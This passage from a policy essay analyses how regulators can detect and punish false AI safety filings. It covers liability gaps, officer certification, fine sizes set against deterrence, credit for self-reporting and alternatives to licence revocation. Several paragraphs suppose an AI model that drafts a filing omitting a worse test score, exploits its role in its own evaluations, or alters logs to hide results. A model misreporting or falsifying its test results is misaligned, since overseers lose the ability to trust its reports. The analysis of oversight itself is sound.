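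The FCC caught RKO partly because RKO's parent company had told the SEC and shareholders more than RKO told the FCC. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's safety filing with its prospectus or its reports to EU regulators. A contradiction proves that somebody at the company had the information, but not that whoever wrote the safety filing did, since different people may have written the two documents. The documents may also differ innocently if the regulators define "incident" differently.

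Regulators can compare companies' filings only if they can see each other's confidential files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending New York's confidential reports securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. If developers gave every test run a number and used it in all their filings, officials could quickly see whether two documents described the same test.

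### When a model writes the filing

All of these tools depend on somebody at the company having read the important facts. AI developers increasingly use their own models to run safety tests and summarize the results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model probes another and a third grades the conversations. In its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this role but did not consider the risk significant.

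Suppose a model runs the weapons test twice and logs both scores, 12 and 31. Another model drafts the filing and reports 12. An employee skims the draft and submits it, and no human has seen the 31. Under the one-employee rule, nobody lied. The *Bank of New England* rule doesn't help either, because it combines what employees know, and a model is not an employee.

Legal scholars have begun to describe this gap. According to the law firm Wiggin, *AI and the Law* (2025) by the Law Commission of England and Wales raises the possibility of "liability gaps" in which no person is responsible for what an AI system did. Petrin (2026) finds that most rules on corporate liability can adapt to AI, but that those requiring knowledge or intent are vulnerable. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes the lawyer Joe Hall, who warns that liability under securities law "depends on pinpointing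 who decided what, and why".

One answer is to attribute the model's conduct to the company. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind, because courts infer it from conduct and impute it to companies. Courts can therefore hold the people and firms behind an AI system responsible without deciding whether the system has a mind. This works well for showing that the company made the statement. It is less convincing as proof that the company lied, because a court that refuses to combine what innocent employees separately knew would probably hesitate to find guilt where no human knew anything.

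Another is to treat a company as knowing what its systems have recorded. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks recorded in its system's logs. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a formal measure of corporate knowledge, based on how easily and reliably a company can retrieve a fact. By that measure the developer knew about the 31, since a simple search would have found it.

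But frontier developers store far more data than they can review, and they could reduce what they "know" by logging less. A narrower rule would reduce both problems. The law could require certain logs and presume that a company knows about any result its systems flagged as crossing a safety threshold, starting a few days after the flag. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the alert was lost despite a sound system for handling alerts.

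A simpler approach avoids the question of what the machine knew. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an early version of an article by the law professor Noam Kolt, cites a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to judge AI agents by objective standards because the agents lack intentions. For a filing, that would mean asking whether a reasonable company would have submitted it after proper checks. New York's good-faith exception already allows this question, so the state could fine a developer for the unread 31. The gap remains for bans and prosecutions, which need proof about a person.

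Certification can fill part of it if the signer has to certify both the result and that she checked it. Suppose the head of evaluation signs a statement that she compared the reported score with the original logs on June 3. If the access records show that she never opened the logs, she has knowingly made a false statement about her own conduct. Prosecutors would not have to prove that she knew about the 31.

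Such a system failed at American mortgage companies during the foreclosure crisis, when employees signed sworn statements that they had personally checked borrowers' files but had not done so. One employee at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities over this and other abuses. Requiring signed statements had not ensured that employees read the files, though the false signatures made the misconduct easier to prove.

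AI evaluations produce too much material for a person to check in full. Anthropic searched its 141,006 test runs in July 2026, and a person spending five minutes on each would have needed almost six working years. A signer therefore has to rely on software, often another AI model, which may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the draft. Kolt (2026) warns that conventional monitoring may not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

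The certificate should therefore separate what a person checked from what software checked and what nobody checked. A person should check the figures that could change a safety decision against the original logs. Most filings might have a few dozen of these. For the rest, the company could test its checking system by planting errors in draft reports. If the system caught only 12 of 20 planted errors, the signer would know it was unreliable and could not reasonably certify the report until the company had improved the system.

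A careful signer could approve a false report if a model had altered the logs or hidden a result. Punishing her would be unfair and would give the company a scapegoat. The company should still have to correct the filing and report the deception as a safety incident, because a model that falsifies its own test results may be more dangerous than the true results would have shown.

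## Penalties, credit for correction and loss of a license

Once the government has proved that a filing was false, it must choose a sanction. A company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, but if the only alternative is to close the company, officials may never dare to do it. The choice also affects whether companies admit mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

### The fines in current laws and bills

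New York fines a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year. The smallest company the rule covers has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so a full year of fines would equal about 0.073% of its revenue. The text from the New York State Senate allows up to two years between renewals, and a developer that hid an investor for that long would pay at most $730,000 under this clause.

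The state may be able to seek more than the daily fine, which comes "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act. The New York State Legislature also let the Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement could count as a required document, though a developer would argue that the legislature deliberately set a smaller fine for it. The same caps apply to false safety statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework.

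California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, with no higher cap for repeat offenders, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

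The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counts each day that a violation continues as a separate one. For a missing or false disclosure statement, the fine would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The fine for violating an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

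A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would also move the state to daily fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, and require a senior officer to certify filings.

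In the European Union, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026). It is the only one of these caps that grows with the company's sales. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the violation, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise a fine.

### How large a fine has to be

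The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the gain from an offense against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule and has a chance *p* of having to pay a fine *F*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. Breaking the rule is profitable whenever *G* is larger than *p* × *F*, so the fine should be at least *G* ÷ *p*.

Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by filing a false safety report to release a model early, and the state has a 25% chance of detecting the lie. The fine should be at least $50 million ÷ 0.25, or $200 million. If the fine were $100 million, the expected fine would be only $25 million and the lie would still be profitable.

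A $200 million fine is enough only if every detected case leads to a fine. If the state could prove only 60% of the cases it detected, the chance of paying would fall to 15% and the necessary fine would rise to $333 million. Even if the state could prove every case, the necessary fine would be about $293 million for a company that could put off payment for four years and expects to earn 10% a year on its money.

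The table applies each cap to a single 30-day violation by a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover. The last column shows the largest gain that the maximum fine would offset if the developer had a 25% chance of paying it.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Maximum in the example | Largest gain it would cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $30,000 | $7,500 |
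| FRONTIER Act disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $750,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, other filing duties | $1 million a day | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | $1 million a day | $30 million | $7.5 million |
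| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | $3 million a day | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million | $150 million |

Only the EU's cap exceeds $200 million. Under any of the American rules, the developer in the example would still profit from a first violation even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty.

Prosecutors could increase the total by counting several violations. California would need 200 violations to reach $200 million, and New York would need 68 if every violation after the first were penalized as a later violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting 200 days would be enough. But a developer could argue that making a false statement is a single act that ends on the day of publication. The federal bill does not settle this point, but it would if it said that the violation continues until the developer corrects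 the statement.

The EU's formula is also weak against a laboratory that spends billions on training but has little revenue. The fine would be capped at €15 million, which would offset only a gain of less than €4 million in the example. SB 1047's formula would allow a larger fine because it was based on what the developer spent, although that fine would shrink as training became cheaper. A law could use whichever figure was higher.

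The calculation counts only the fine, but a developer caught lying about safety might also lose customers, government contracts and lawsuits. If those losses came to $100 million, a fine of $100 million would be enough. But a company that believes an early release will make it the market leader may value the release at far more than $50 million, and nobody outside the company can check its estimate.

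Some economists would base fines on the harm an offense causes rather than the offender's gain, so that companies could still break a rule when the benefit to society exceeded the harm. That makes more sense for a delivery driver who parks illegally than for a company that makes false safety filings, since a company's profit from a lie is little reason to tolerate it.

A government can also deter lies by catching more of them. If audits and automatic test logs raised the chance of detection to 80%, the necessary fine in the example would fall to $62.5 million. Very large fines, by contrast, give a company more reason to destroy evidence and fight for years in court. And because shareholders pay the fine, an executive who gained from the early release may lose very little, however large the fine is.

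### Credit for correcting a filing

A developer that discovers its own mistake may be the only one who knows about it. If the fine is the same whether it reports the mistake or is caught, it has a reason to stay quiet. Many regulators therefore reduce or waive penalties for companies that report their own mistakes, even where the law already requires them to correct their filings.

The NRC's enforcement policy does this in steps. If a nuclear company has had no other serious violation recently, and this one was neither willful nor among the most serious, the company can normally avoid a fine by fixing the problem promptly and thoroughly. Otherwise, the NRC also considers who found the problem. A company that found the problem and fixed it well normally pays nothing. One that did only one of those things pays the standard fine, and one that did neither pays double. If an accident or equipment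 failure exposed the problem, the NRC considers whether the company had missed earlier chances to find it.

When a company has submitted inaccurate information, the NRC has generally taken no action over the original error if the company promptly found and corrected it before the agency relied on the information or questioned it. Once the agency has done either, some enforcement normally follows even if the company corrects the error.

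The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets airlines and other certificate holders avoid a fine altogether. The FAA closes the case with a letter of correction if:

- the company reported the violation immediately, before the agency learned of it in another way;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- the violation does not raise doubts about whether the company is qualified to hold its certificate;
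- the company stopped the violation as soon as it discovered it;
- the company has a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

Under the FAA's disclosure program, a company generally gets no credit for a disclosure it makes during an investigation or in anticipation of one. But the program depends on officials enforcing its conditions. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It flew those planes on 1,451 more flights over about the next week, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. After two FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million the next year.

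Companies can also exploit these programs by waiting to report a violation until someone is about to find it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a similar program at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2008. They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the agency had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Some may have started looking harder for violations, but others may have confessed because they expected to be caught.

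A developer could easily wait to confess until just before an audit if audits came on a predictable date, as Illinois's annual audits might. Suppose the developer in the earlier example can foresee four out of five discoveries and avoids the fine each time by confessing first. Its chance of paying the fine falls from 25% to 5%, so the necessary fine rises from $200 million to $1 billion.

The EPA guards against this partly by reserving the right to collect whatever a company gained by breaking the law, even when it waives the rest of the penalty. In the example, the developer would still profit from the lie on average, because it would usually keep its whole $50 million gain. It would have a 20% chance of handing that gain back and a 5% chance of paying $200 million, for an expected cost of $20 million.

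A late confession should therefore earn only a small discount. If the developer received 25% off for confessing at the last minute, a $250 million fine would be enough to deter it. Some discount should remain, because otherwise a company that had already waited too long would have no reason to come forward. Only companies that correct an honest error by the legal deadline should be fully forgiven, and dated test logs would show when a company first had the facts.

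Two cases from 2026 show how much the conditions for credit matter. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach before Services Australia had noticed it, so the company would get full credit under a rule based only on who reported first. A program like the FAA's would probably reject the disclosure because OpenAI waited weeks to make it. Under the NRC's approach, Anthropic would deserve credit for searching its old test runs, but officials would also ask why it had not found the break-ins sooner.

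The current AI laws do not expressly offer such a bargain. California and New York scale their fines to the severity of the violation, so a court might take a prompt correction into account. The European Commission says it must consider how long a violation lasted and any commitments the company has made, including under the code of practice. A developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing mistake would have to guess how much these provisions would reduce its fine.

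### Why revocation is hard to threaten

A licensing agency could go beyond fines and revoke a developer's license, but the threat works only if the developer believes officials would carry it out. Revocation would cut off customers who had built products on the developer's models, perhaps overnight. If the military or intelligence services used the same models, the government would lose access too. Ministers might also fear giving a foreign rival an advantage. A developer that knows this can safely ignore a regulator whose only serious sanction is revocation.

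Prosecutors have faced the same difficulty with large companies. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The firm gave up auditing listed companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy.

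An AI developer's models would also still exist after its license was revoked. Somebody would have to guard the weights while the staff looked for other jobs, and a theft during that period could do more harm than the original violation. A regulator could prepare by requiring each developer to write a closure plan, just as large American banks must plan for their own failure. The plan would specify who would keep the weights secure, which services would continue for a time, and who would pay. Revocation would then be less disruptive, which would make the threat of it more credible.

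### Crown Resorts

In October 2021 a royal commission in the Australian state of Victoria reported that Crown Resorts' Melbourne subsidiary was unsuitable to hold its casino license, but recommended giving the company two years to reform. The commissioner, Ray Finkelstein, found that Crown had helped criminals launder money, exploited problem gamblers, underpaid its casino tax and misled the regulator. He recommended against closing the casino immediately because that would have hurt the state's economy, suppliers and thousands of employees.

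The state appointed a special manager, Stephen O'Bryan, who could see the casino's records and give directions to its board. Parliament also raised the maximum fine for the casino from A$1 million to A$100 million. In 2022 the regulator fined Crown A$80 million over one set of violations and A$120 million over another.

The most useful part of the design was that Crown would lose its license by default at the end of the process unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. Officials in Victoria therefore had to justify keeping the casino open, whereas in an ordinary revocation officials must take the unpopular step of closing the business, and delay favors the company. The regulator decided in March 2024 that Crown was suitable, and Crown kept its license.

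The case does not prove that supervision reformed the company. The investment firm Blackstone bought Crown in 2022, and most of Crown's directors and senior managers had changed by the time the regulator cleared it. A company whose founders keep control might respond differently. The regulator may also have found it hard to refuse to clear a company it had spent two years trying to rescue.

A casino is also safer to leave open than a laboratory that might be training a dangerous model. Two more years of misconduct in Melbourne could have done serious harm, but of a kind the state had already seen. If an AI developer had hidden evidence that its next model could attack power grids, a special manager would need to be able to stop work on that model on the first day. The manager would also need engineers who understood the training systems, and few such engineers work outside the leading companies.

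Crown's casino in Sydney shows that withholding permission is easier than taking it away. A separate inquiry in New South Wales found the company unsuitable in February 2021, before the casino had opened for gambling. The state kept the gaming floors closed until August 2022, although the hotel and restaurants in the same building were open. No gamblers or casino staff in Sydney depended on the gaming floors yet.

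### Sanctions between a fine and revocation

An AI regulator could apply the Sydney approach by stopping a developer's new projects while leaving its existing models available. The Federal Reserve did something similar to Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and lifted the limit only in June 2025. Customers could use their accounts throughout.

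If a developer lied to release a model early, a delay would match the offense better than a fine. The deterrence rule works with time as well as money. For example, if the lie gained the company a month and the chance of detection was 25%, the regulator could delay its next release by four months, without estimating what a month's lead was worth in dollars. The order should still allow security fixes and safety updates, but it should cover internal use, because a developer can gain a great deal from a new model before selling it to anyone.

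Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act already contains much of the wording that a partial suspension would need. An order could restrict a model only for certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by renaming the model. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

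But the power would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk, and a false filing might not reveal one. Congress could create a separate power to suspend a developer for dishonesty. Stronger powers have some support outside government. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for federal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

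Conditions on a license are milder. A regulator could require a developer that had misreported its tests to repeat them under observation, use a different evaluator, or file every month instead of every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra outside assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a safety incident. The developer would have to describe how it planned to make the assessor's recommended fixes, and could be fined for failing to reply. But the bill leaves later regulations to specify when a developer must make those fixes.

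A monitor can check whether a company keeps such promises. The regulator should choose the monitor, even though the company pays, and should receive the monitor's reports at the same time as the company. A monitor could have told prosecutors sooner that Boeing was breaking its 2021 agreement, though it might not have prevented the breach.

Bans on individuals address cases where an executive profits from a lie and shareholders pay for it. They also avoid the main difficulty with revocation, because a company can keep operating without one of its managers. They should require proof of recklessness, as proposed earlier. A ban would do little if the banned person kept enough votes to choose and direct a successor, so the regulator would also need the power to place those votes with an independent trustee until the ban ended.

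For the most serious cases, an AI law could combine these measures with Victoria's deadline. A developer that deliberately deceived the regulator about a dangerous capability would immediately lose permission to start large training runs or release new models. Its existing services could continue under a special manager, unless they were too dangerous. The license would expire after two years unless the regulator concluded that the company was fit to hold it and published its reasons.
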